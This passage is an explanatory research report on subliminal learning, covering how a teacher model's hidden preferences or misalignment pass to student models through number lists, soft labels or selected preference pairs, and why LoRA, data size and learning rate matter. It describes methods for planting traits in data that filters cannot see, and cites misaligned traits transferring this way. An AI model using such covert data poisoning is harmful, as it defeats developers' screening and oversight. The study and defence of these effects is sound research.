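# When hidden preferences transfer through fine-tuning: data size, base model and targeted signals

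## What is a hidden preference, and what counts as its transfer?

A hidden preference is a preference or trait of the person or machine that produced some training data, which the data itself neither states nor discusses. Language models trained on the data sometimes acquire the preference anyway. In the best-known demonstration, a model instructed to love owls writes only lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a second model names the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, calling it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

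The effect matters because models now supply much of what other models learn from. Feng, Springer and colleagues point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that models write synthetic training data, filter pretraining text, label preferences and judge outputs. A developer who screens such data for unwanted content may find nothing to remove. But the same lists of numbers can strongly change one model and barely change another that was trained a little differently.

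### How a model learns from examples

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. Pretraining sets the weights by training the model to predict a large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, which a developer picks to shape the model's behaviour. The base model is the pretrained model from which fine-tuning starts. In most of the experiments discussed here, the base model's maker has already tuned it for conversation.

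The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a prompt $p$ with a response $r$, and training adjusts the weights to maximise the total log-probability of the responses:

$$\sum_i \log P(r_i \mid p_i)$$

A model trained this way can also acquire hidden preferences, even though developers expect it to acquire the intended behaviour "and little else" (Shetty, Syla and Li, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes, 2026).

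Often nobody has a model answer to hand, but people can still judge which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned such judgments into a training objective, now known as DPO. Each example consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

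where the gain $g(y)$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of a response:

$$g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the chosen response more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the frozen copy does. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss for every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. A preference pair records which response was chosen but not why, so the choice can reflect a reason that nobody wrote down.

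Both methods can change all of a model's weights or only a few. Full fine-tuning changes them all. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where $r$ is the rank. The factor $\alpha$ scales the correction. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, a size found in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 8 have fewer than 200,000 in total. A rank-1 correction can change the layer's output only along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input, and each further rank adds one more direction.

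LoRA is efficient enough that the review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls it the standard way to fine-tune large models, and most experiments on hidden preferences use it. Another review, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), reports that LoRA keeps a model closer to its pretrained knowledge than full fine-tuning does, and that LoRA's results depend more on the learning rate (the size of each training step). Both differences affect whether a hidden preference transfers.

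A student model can train on either hard or soft labels from a teacher model. Suppose the teacher, partway through a list of numbers, gives the digit 3 a probability of 60 per cent and the digit 7 25 per cent, and spreads the rest over everything else in its vocabulary. With hard labels, the student trains on text sampled from the teacher, so at this position it gets a single digit, probably a 3. With soft labels, it trains on the whole list of probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used such "soft targets" to train a small model from a large one.

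Soft labels carry much more information per token, and they make it less clear what "hidden" means. As Tang, Anand and Paulo note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the teacher's full list of probabilities can include those for animal names even where the text mentions no animal. In their soft-label experiments, the student writes the text by continuing ordinary documents, and the teacher only supplies probabilities at each position, so a person reading the text would find nothing from the teacher in it.

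### The number-sequence experiment

The original experiment used hard labels. Later groups have copied its simple procedure closely enough that their papers give all the detail needed.

A system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives ahead of the user's message, turns an ordinary model into the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a title whose claim Feng and colleagues have since refuted, quotes the cat version. It opens "You love cats. You think about cats all the time", names cats as the model's favourite animal, and instructs the model to fill its answers with that love. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) tested similar prompts for four animals on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. With these prompts, the teacher named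 the target animal 98 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent under its default prompt.

The experimenters then ask the teacher for numbers. In a typical request from their replication, Feng and colleagues gave the teacher 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asked for up to ten more values of at most three digits, separated by commas, with no other text. The teacher with the owl preference continued with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436 and so on. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The remaining examples, commonly about 10,000, are the carrier data, which is the unrelated material through which the preference may pass.

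The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and learns from the surviving prompts and replies by supervised fine-tuning. It never receives the system prompt about owls. The experimenters then ask it 50 differently worded questions, each requesting its favourite animal in one word, and count how often the answer contains "owl". Because a model's answers vary, they ask each question many times. Feng and colleagues drew 20 answers per question, and Nief and colleagues drew 100.

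The main result was that the student became significantly more likely to answer "owl". In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that the effect also occurs when the training data is computer code or written-out chains of reasoning instead of numbers, and that the original authors produced it with a teacher that had acquired its trait through fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Hu and colleagues list misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what a model's developers intend, among the traits that transferred.

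The result was less general than the owl example suggests. According to Nief and colleagues, the original paper found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which were fine-tuned through the company's paid service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains a model, so outsiders cannot tell which settings produced the most dependable results. In the open Qwen model, the original paper found transfer for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix), and not for the owl.

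In the original experiment, the preference did not transfer when teacher and student came from independently initialised models, whose pretraining began from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues therefore concluded that transfer through numbers requires a shared base model. Blank and colleagues also infer that the numbers contain traces specific to one model rather than a meaning that any competent reader could decode. Later experiments have found some transfer between different models, usually weaker, so the requirement is not absolute. The failure still counts against the most obvious mundane explanation, that references to owls got past the filter, because a student from another model family should have been able to pick those up too.

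### Measuring transfer

A student that names owls after training has not necessarily learned that from its teacher. The base model may have liked owls to begin with, and fine-tuning on any numbers at all disturbs a model's answers. Sound experiments therefore train a second student, the control student, in the same way on data from a source without the preference. Transfer is the difference between the two:

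$$\text{transfer} = \text{rate of the trait in the student} - \text{rate of the trait in the control student}$$

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) shows why the subtraction matters. In its experiment on models that handle images as well as text, one teacher learned to pick the panda whenever it saw one beside another animal. A control teacher saw the same pairs but learned to pick the panda exactly half the time. Both teachers then counted coloured shapes in synthetic images and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. The two students trained on the same images and prompts, and only the numbers differed. Each student then chose one picture from each of 1,200 panels of six animals.

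In the strongest case, the student of the teacher that preferred pandas chose the panda in 40.42 per cent of panels, and the control student chose it in 30.50 per cent. The transfer is the difference, 9.92 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.83 to 12.08). Random choice among six pictures would give 16.7 per cent, almost 24 points below the first student's rate. More than half of that gap also appears in the control student, so that part does not come from the teacher's preference.

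The right control depends on how the teacher got its trait. For their hard-label experiments, Tang and colleagues train control students on numbers from the unaltered base model. For soft labels, they use a "placebo" teacher fine-tuned on synthetic documents that never mention animals, so that the control also reflects the teacher's extra training. Some studies use no control student. Feng and colleagues, for example, mostly compare their students with the model before fine-tuning, which cannot separate the effect of the teacher's preference from the side effects of training on numbers. This matters little when a student names cats in most of its answers, but the side effects could fully explain a shift of a few points.

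In this report, a preference counts as transferred only if it shows up on questions unrelated to the training data. A student that only learns to write numbers in its teacher's style does not qualify. The usual question about a favourite animal is unrelated to the training data, but it can miss preferences that appear elsewhere. Feng and colleagues found that many of their Qwen students answered it with "Qwen", their own name, yet mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for something ordinary such as a short story. They recommend measuring both direct answers and these mentions. To avoid finding a preference where there is none, Tang and colleagues measure the probability of the animal's name directly, then check it on sums and factual questions where an animal would make no sense. A model that has become more likely to say "bear" everywhere has not acquired a preference for bears.

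### Where a hidden signal can come from

In the experiments so far, the signal came from a teacher model with a trait. An experimenter can give the teacher this trait by prompting, fine-tuning, or steering. Steering adds a fixed direction, called the steering vector, to the model's internal activity as it runs. Instead of writing the training data, the teacher can supply probabilities, as in soft-label training, or score data that another model wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), for example, a model with a favourite animal scores number sequences that a neutral student wrote.

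A signal can also come from selecting existing data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in a conference paper also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with a collection of preference pairs and a system prompt that describes the trait they want. For each pair, they measure how much the prompt increases a model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. If the model finds the chosen response twice as likely as the rejected one without the prompt, and three times as likely with it, the pair scores log(3/2), or about 0.41. Their method, logit-linear selection, keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains the student only on those. They write no new data, and they remove examples that bear directly on the trait. In one demonstration, the prompt told the model to respond in Spanish, and the student began to answer in Spanish even though the pairs contained none.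 The selected data also worked on students from other model families.

Experiments have shown that both teachers and data selection can transfer preferences, at least for simple traits and under suitable training. In both kinds of experiment, someone generated or chose the data with a particular preference in mind, so the signal is targeted. An incidental signal is a trace that the source leaves without anyone intending it or selecting for it. For example, if a company used a model to write training data without knowing that the model had some quirk, the model could leave a trace of that quirk in the data.

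People could also leave incidental signals. Preference data often comes from paid raters, and a cohort of raters (a group who share a trait such as nationality) might favour certain answers to harmless questions in ways that correlate with their opinions on other matters. If so, a model trained on their choices about recipes or travel plans could shift towards their politics. This possibility is the least settled. The raters share no base model with the student, no system prompt describes them, and nobody has selected the pairs that carry the most signal. The evidence is also thin. *Do LLMs Learn Hidden Preferences from Neutral Feedback* tested this directly with national cohorts, but it had only about 600 preference pairs per cohort and used a very small model. The paper warns that the model's existing biases could easily overwhelm any faint signal.

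## How can data that never mentions a preference carry it?

An explanation has to show how a preference for owls changes the numbers that the teacher writes, and how learning to write those numbers changes the student's answers to questions about animals. For the first step, a model uses the same weights for everything it writes, and a system prompt about owls affects its internal activity whatever the reply is about, so the odds of one number over another are likely to shift a little. The second step is harder to explain, because a student could reproduce a slight shift in its numbers in many ways, and most of them would have nothing to do with owls.

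Researchers have tried to explain the second step through the model's weights, its output probabilities and its internal activity. These explanations describe the same training run at different levels, so more than one can be right.

### Moving towards the teacher's weights

Suppose the teacher got its preference through fine-tuning. Teacher and student both start from the base model's weights $\theta_0$, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Fine-tuning moved the teacher to

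$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the distance moved. Training on the teacher's numbers then moves the student by a small update $\delta$. Hatami and colleagues work out how this changes the student's squared distance from the teacher:

$$\|\theta_0+\delta-\theta_T\|^2 - \|\theta_0-\theta_T\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta^\top\Delta$$

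The inner product $\delta^\top\Delta$ measures how far the update goes in the teacher's direction. If it is positive, the last term reduces the distance. The term $\|\delta\|^2$ increases the distance, but halving the update cuts this term to a quarter and the last term only to a half. So a small enough update with a positive inner product always brings the student closer to the teacher.

Moving closer to the teacher favours the transfer of its preference but does not guarantee it. Let $P(\theta)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ picks the teacher's favourite animal. A small update $\delta$ changes $P$ by about $\nabla P^\top\delta$. We can write $\delta = \alpha\Delta + \rho$, where $\alpha\Delta$ lies along the teacher's direction and $\rho$ is at right angles to it. The first part contributes $\alpha\nabla P^\top\Delta$, which is positive whenever $\alpha$ is, because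 the teacher acquired its preference by moving along $\Delta$. The remainder $\rho$ can add to this contribution or cancel it.

Why should training on numbers produce an aligned update at all? According to Tang and colleagues, the original paper's theoretical analysis showed that it does under suitable conditions, provided that teacher and student share their starting weights. A simplified case gives the idea. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. On those prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the update is $\delta = \eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$, and therefore

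$$\delta^\top\Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

Because a squared length cannot be negative, training on any prompt where fine-tuning changed the teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompt is about.

According to Blank and colleagues, the original paper also showed the effect in a small image-recognition network. A teacher network learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten outputs, one for each digit. A student network then learned to match only the teacher's three additional outputs, which played no part in the classification. The student recognised more than half of the test digits, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

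The argument has limits for language models. It describes small updates near the starting point, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. It also requires a teacher whose weights have changed, so it doesn't explain why teachers that get their preference from a system prompt pass it on too. A prompted teacher has the same weights as the base model, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and the argument gives no direction for the student to move in.

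### Many weak pushes in one direction

Shetty and colleagues start from a model's output probabilities, which lets them treat system prompts directly. They assume that every system prompt $s$ has a vector $\phi(s)$, and every pair of a user prompt $p$ and a response $r$ has a vector $\psi(p,r)$, such that

$$\log P(r\mid s,p) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p,r)\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product. The assumption is called log-linearity because the logarithm of the probability is linear in each vector. It is a meaningful restriction only if the vectors have few entries compared with the number of possible prompts and responses. The log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every pair of prompt and response. The assumption is that combinations of a limited number of patterns can approximately reproduce this table, which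 means that the table has approximately low rank.

A system prompt then acts as a direction. The direction for loving owls is $v = \phi(\text{owls}) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty system prompt. The owl prompt raises the log-probability of a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ by about $\langle v, \psi(p,r)\rangle$. The increase is large for "I really love owls" and slightly positive for some lists of numbers.

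Fine-tuning takes place without the owl prompt. Under the assumption, the total log-probability that it maximises is

$$\sum_i \log P(r_i\mid p_i) \approx \Big\langle \phi(\varnothing), \sum_i \psi(p_i,r_i)\Big\rangle$$

Shetty and colleagues also assume that training mostly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$ and leaves the $\psi$ vectors roughly unchanged. Training then pushes $\phi(\varnothing)$ towards the sum of the examples' vectors. If that sum has a positive inner product with $v$, the model starts to behave as if it had received the owl prompt. No single example needs a visible link to owls, because the effect depends only on the sum.

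Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) give good evidence for the first assumption in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built sections of such tables for a range of open models, with up to 10,000 openings and as many continuations. Low-rank approximations fitted well, and the regular way their error fell with rank stayed the same as the tables grew. The structure was absent at the start of pretraining but emerged early. Relationships between the rows survived even when they replaced the continuations with random tokens, which makes it more plausible that meaningless numbers could reveal something about a system prompt.

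Shetty and colleagues' second assumption, that the $\psi$ vectors are about the same in every model, is shakier. If it were strictly true, one model's owl numbers should transfer the preference to a student from any other model family, and mostly they do not.

The theory also requires the teacher's numbers to be more likely under the trait prompt than under neutral prompts. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, prove that this holds on average. They define a response's preference gap as its log-probability under the trait prompt minus its average log-probability under several neutral prompts. The average gap over responses the teacher writes under the trait prompt equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), averaged over the neutral prompts. This divergence is never negative, and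 it is positive whenever the trait prompt changes the distribution of responses.

Most individual responses can still have a negative gap. Suppose the owl prompt raises the chance of a 7 from 10 to 11 per cent. Each 7 has a gap of log(0.11/0.10), or about +0.095, and every other digit has a gap of log(0.89/0.90), or about −0.011. So 89 per cent of the teacher's digits count slightly against the owl, but the average gap across all digits is still positive, at about 0.0005.

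A purely illustrative calculation shows how such a weak signal can win. Suppose that each example pushes the student towards the trait by 0.02 on average, in units where the random variation between examples has a standard deviation of 1, and that the pushes are independent. After $n$ examples the average total push is $0.02n$, while the standard deviation of the random part is $\sqrt{n}$. In units of the noise, the total push is therefore

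$$\frac{0.02\,n}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.02\sqrt{n}$$

At 600 examples the push is about 0.5 times the size of the noise, and if the noise follows a bell curve, nearly a third of students would end up moving away from the trait. At 10,000 examples, the usual size of a number-sequence dataset, the ratio is 2 and only about one student in 44 would move the wrong way. At 250,000 it is 10, and practically none would. The figure of 0.02 is invented, but whatever its value, the ratio grows with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as much data makes the signal ten times clearer.

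The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the examples are independent. Examples from one teacher resemble each other, and later examples act on a model that earlier ones have already changed. Repeating examples does not add new data either. Lawrence Feng (2026) points out in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* that repeating 10,000 examples reuses the same informative tokens. More data helps only if the added examples still lean towards the trait on average.

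Liu and colleagues looked for this accumulation while training two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For 1,000 single examples, they measured how far one training step moved the student in the trait direction. This movement correlated only weakly with the example's preference gap (0.05 to 0.27). They then sorted the examples by gap into ten groups and trained one student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Accumulation is one reason for the increase, but averaging must be another, since ten group means are far less noisy than 1,000 single examples.

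Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence by blocking the movement with a penalty in the training objective, which kept the student within a narrow band along the trait direction. In students of a teacher prompted to be misaligned, the penalty cut the rate of malicious answers from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent, and the students still learned the number task almost as well. This shows that movement along the trait direction affects the outcome. The data's preference gap predicts transfer less reliably. When the group trained students on six batches of 10,000 examples sorted by gap, transfer of the owl preference in Qwen fell steeply from the top batch downwards, but in Llama only the top batch had any advantage.

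Feng and colleagues suggest another reason more data could help. With more distinct examples, training may favour simpler solutions, and they hypothesise that these express the hidden preference more strongly. A constant shift in the model's internal activity would be one such solution.

### A steering vector that the student learns

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. Steering adds its vector to this stream. Blank and colleagues propose that a system prompt about cats works much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher generated builds a similar vector into the student.

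They define two vectors. Let $h(s,x)$ be the residual stream when a model receives system prompt $s$ and number prompt $x$, measured just before the reply begins. Averaging over many number prompts,

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{base}}(\text{trait},x) - h_{\text{base}}(\text{neutral},x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral},x) - h_{\text{base}}(\text{neutral},x)\big]$$

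The teacher vector captures how the trait prompt changes an unchanged model. The student vector captures how the fine-tuned student differs from the unchanged model when neither has a trait prompt. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student vector turned steadily towards the teacher vector. In control students, the cosine similarity between the two vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) stayed at about 0.1.

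Similar directions could be a side effect of transfer, so Blank and colleagues intervened on each vector to test whether it could produce the trait by itself and whether the trait could appear without it.

| Vector | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Replace the trait prompt with the vector while the model writes the numbers | Students acquire the trait well above the base model's rate |
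| Teacher | Keep the trait prompt but remove the vector while the model writes the numbers | Nearly all transfer disappears |
| Student | Add the vector to the base model, with no fine-tuning | The base model expresses the trait much more often |
| Student | Reset the student's activity along the vector to the base model's level | More than half of the trait disappears |

These results held in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Blank and colleagues found the same pattern with computer code, paraphrased text, and a teacher that had learned its preference through fine-tuning. In Qwen, however, adding the student vector did not fully reproduce the student's preference for cats, and removing it did not eliminate that preference.

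The account offers an explanation of how filtered data can still carry a preference. Adding a vector to a model's activations has some effects that anyone can recognize, such as praise for cats, and others that are specific to that model, such as slightly different odds for the next digit. The filter removes the recognizable effects from the training data but leaves the model-specific ones. The student can fit the numbers by learning the vector, and it then shows the recognizable effects too.

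Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors. The students learned those vectors too, but acquired no recognisable trait because the vectors had no readable meaning. Whether a trait transfers should then depend on how well a single vector can express it. To test this, Blank and colleagues steered Qwen with the teacher vector for each of 16 animals and measured how often it named that animal. This steerability had a correlation of 0.752 with the rate at which a trained student named the animal. Steering never made Qwen name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those four preferences transferred.

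The peacock was an exception to this pattern, because steering produced it often but the student had not acquired the preference after two passes through the data. After ten passes, the student showed the preference about as often as steering predicted. Steerability may therefore indicate how strong a preference can become, but not how quickly it develops. A failure after two passes doesn't prove that a preference cannot transfer. Blank and colleagues also acknowledge that their Qwen results were less clear-cut when they extended training to ten passes.

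Other experiments have challenged the theory. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students imitate a steering vector when the experimenter steered the teacher, but not when the teacher got its trait from a prompt. In the most telling test, a single steering vector was trained on the teacher's data in place of ordinary fine-tuning. The vector passed on the trait even better than LoRA did when the data came from steered teachers, but showed no reliable transfer when it came from prompted teachers. If students of prompted teachers learned only a steering vector, the trait should have transferred from their data too.

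A measurement by Blank and colleagues helps to explain the conflict. They checked how well the base model predicted the numbers of a teacher that loved cats. Giving the base model the cat prompt improved its predictions, and adding the teacher vector at one position in the text achieved about 32 per cent of that improvement. This one addition therefore misses most of the prompt's effect on the numbers, so the student of a prompted teacher has much else to imitate. Fine-tuning on prompted data probably produces a more complicated change whose average happens to point along the teacher vector. That average could account for much of the student's talk about cats even if the student mainly learns something other than a constant vector from the numbers.

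According to its abstract, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also found that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama. Noise is unlikely to sharpen a model's concept of an owl, so the result suggests that arbitrary details of the weights help carry the signal. This fits parameter alignment at least as well as steering vectors. The digit-recognition network provides similar evidence. When Blank and colleagues let the student network learn only constant additions, the equivalent of steering vectors, its accuracy stayed close to chance.

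Tang and colleagues question whether steerability adds much to what simpler measurements already predict. They trained 102 copies of Pythia-160M, a small research model, to prefer dogs, then trained a student on the numbers each of these teachers produced. Steerability correlated with transfer at 0.80. The strength of the teacher's own preference, which can be measured without vectors by asking the teacher about its favourite animal, correlated with transfer at 0.86. Once they accounted for this, steerability explained only another 0.3 percentage points of the variation in transfer.

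This does not refute the 16-animal result, because Tang and colleagues compared teachers that preferred the same animal to different degrees, while Blank and colleagues compared different animals. Steerability could still explain why a preference for cats transfers and one for giraffes does not. Establishing that would require comparing many animals, each preferred equally strongly by its teacher. Blank and colleagues also found that transfer needs low-rank training and an adaptive optimizer, but this too is disputed.

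The student may not be learning a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that teachers in earlier preference studies always favoured the trait being tested. A student that says "owl" may have learned to like owls, or only to mention them more often. Using a teacher that disliked owls would help to distinguish the two.

In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often also became more likely to name traits similar to the teacher's, so a teacher that loves emerald could make its student favour a related colour. Tang and colleagues saw a narrower effect in Pythia, where students' probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 29 to 47 percentage points, while the combined probability of nine other animals fell slightly.

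### Where the signal sits in the text

*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposes that certain numbers can carry a preference for an animal because they are linked to it in the model's vocabulary. The last step of a language model turns an internal state of a few thousand values into scores for tens of thousands of tokens. The state has too few dimensions for every token to have an independent direction, so raising one token's score also raises the scores of some others. The paper calls such tokens entangled. If "owl" is entangled with "087", a teacher that prefers owls will write 087 a little more often, and a student that learns to do the same will become a little more likely to say "owl".

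The idea can be tested without fine-tuning. Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in its system prompt that it loved the number 087, then asked for its favourite animal. The probability of "owl" rose from 1 per cent, making it one of the five most likely answers. Telling the model that it loved 23 raised "cat" from 1 to 90 per cent. Prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while fine-tuning on numbers had worked for 7, and the two methods succeeded and failed on several of the same animals. Zur and colleagues also found that, for most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in that animal's original number dataset than in the others.

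But entanglement explains only part of the transfer. Zur and colleagues themselves stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5 per cent, which should exclude most entangled numbers. The success rate for owls fell from 60 to about 28 per cent, so nearly half of the effect remained. Blank and colleagues report that Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2026) still found transfer after removing entangled tokens from the training data. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also finds that entanglement contributes to the transfer of a preference through number sequences but is not the main cause.

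Another complication, examined in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026), is that Qwen splits a number into several tokens. It has no single token for 087 that could be entangled with "owl", so any link between the two has to involve a sequence of digits.

Schrodi and colleagues, as later papers describe their account, locate the signal elsewhere, in divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would write different things. For example, an owl teacher and a cat teacher might both have written "654, 82". If both would write a 3 next, that token gives a student almost no information about which teacher it is copying. It gives much more if the owl teacher would write a 3 and the cat teacher a 7. The useful finding is that such positions are rare and that removing them can suppress transfer, according to Hatami and colleagues. Blank and colleagues object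 that this locates the signal without explaining how it changes the student. The objection is fair, but the two accounts are compatible.

A simpler possibility is that a teacher that loves dogs just uses certain numbers more often, and their order doesn't matter. Earlier evidence was against this. Tang and colleagues report that shuffling the teacher's numbers across all its responses, which keeps their frequencies but destroys their order, sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma.

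Tang and colleagues tested the idea in smaller models not tuned for conversation. They collected the first number from each of 10,000 replies by a biased teacher and counted how often each number occurred. They then took number lists from the unbiased base model and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to the teacher's counts. The new lists reflected which numbers the teacher favoured, but no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, students trained on these lists showed 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer that the teacher's own lists produced. In four versions of OLMo-1B, another open research model, the figure for an elephant preference was only 5 to 36 per cent.

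Transfer depends on which numbers are frequent. When Tang and colleagues kept the shape of the distribution but reassigned the frequencies to other numbers with the same digit count, transfer fell close to the control level in five of six comparisons.

The high percentages for Pythia come from fine-tuned teachers that had learned to stop early. Their replies contained only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers on average, so there was little or no order to destroy. The artificial lists contained about ten numbers each, which also gave the student many more draws from the teacher's distribution. When Tang and colleagues cut these lists to one number, the share of the dog preference that survived in the original Pythia-160M fell from 62 to 29 per cent. Among teachers that wrote longer replies, even the full artificial lists retained only 11 per cent on average. Number frequencies can therefore carry a preference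 on their own, but the experiment does not show that they carry most of it in ordinary number sequences.

Context also affects how well a student picks up the signal. Tang and colleagues included 10 to 20 example numbers in each prompt for the teacher to continue. When they deleted these examples from the student's training data but left the teacher's replies unchanged, transfer fell by about half. The examples were random, so they could not have carried the preference. They seem to have helped the student learn from the teacher's numbers by showing the context in which the teacher wrote them.

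With soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for animal names carry part of the signal. In one set of experiments, Tang and colleagues trained students only on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Bear-related words appeared among those ten more than a hundred times as often for a teacher with a preference for bears as for the base model. Excluding 43 animal-name tokens from the training objective sharply reduced transfer. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model, although Tang and colleagues could not rule out that other tokens related in meaning to the animals carried it.

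## How much data does transfer need, and how does the training method change that?

In the number-sequence experiment, 10,000 examples can be more than enough or far too few, depending largely on how many of the student's weights can change. A Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student trained through a small LoRA picks up a preference for cats from 10,000 lists of numbers. Under full fine-tuning, the same model shows no sign of this preference after 10,000 lists and needs hundreds of thousands. The kind of training signal matters too. When students learn from a teacher's probabilities instead of its text, a few hundred texts can have most of the effect of 20,000.

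Most early experiments used about 10,000 examples and varied factors other than the amount of data, so the effects of having too little data looked like effects of the training method.

### Why transfer seemed to need LoRA

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on 10,000 number lists at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and also with full fine-tuning. They counted how often the answer to a question about the student's favourite animal contained the teacher's animal:

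| LoRA rank | Answers with "cat" (%) | Answers with "owl" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 10.9 |
| 64 | 10.6 | 21.4 |
| 256 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Transfer rises with rank and then falls, peaking at a different rank for each animal. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer, and Blank and colleagues also found none with it in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of seven or eight billion weights. From these results, hidden preferences seemed to be a side effect of restricting training to a few directions.

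But every run in the table used the same learning rate, 0.0002, and that isn't a fair comparison between ranks. A LoRA correction of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ simple pieces:

$$W - W_0 = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^\top$$

Here $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i^\top$ is a row of $A$. The optimizer in these runs, AdamW, moves each trainable number by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of its gradient, so all the pieces grow at about the same pace. If $\alpha$ stays fixed as the rank rises, dividing by $r$ averages the pieces, and the whole correction grows at a similar pace at every rank. Nief and colleagues instead set $\alpha$ equal to $r$, which makes the factor in front 1, so 256 pieces change a layer much faster than two do. A learning rate that suits rank 8 is therefore too low for rank 2 and may be too high for rank 256.

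### What changes with a tuned learning rate and more data

Lawrence Feng reran the comparison in 2026 with the same model and convention for $\alpha$, but this time tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. The ranks ran from 2 to 256, with full fine-tuning again as the end point.

Choosing training settings only to maximize transfer would be risky, because too high a learning rate can wreck a model. A wrecked model may answer everything with digits or strings of disconnected words, and it might mention cats without having acquired a preference for them. Feng therefore asked each student for short stories, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet judge whether they were readable English, and discarded every student that failed. Tang and colleagues' results with small Pythia models show why such a check is needed. Training the student for longer could increase transfer, but it also made the student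 worse at predicting ordinary text. The control students deteriorated in much the same way without acquiring the preference.

At the shared learning rate of 0.0002, Feng again found that transfer rose and then fell as rank increased. Tuning the learning rate removed the initial rise, because low ranks acquired the cat preference from 10,000 examples once the rate was high enough. At rank 256 and under full fine-tuning, still no learning rate moved the student off the baseline.

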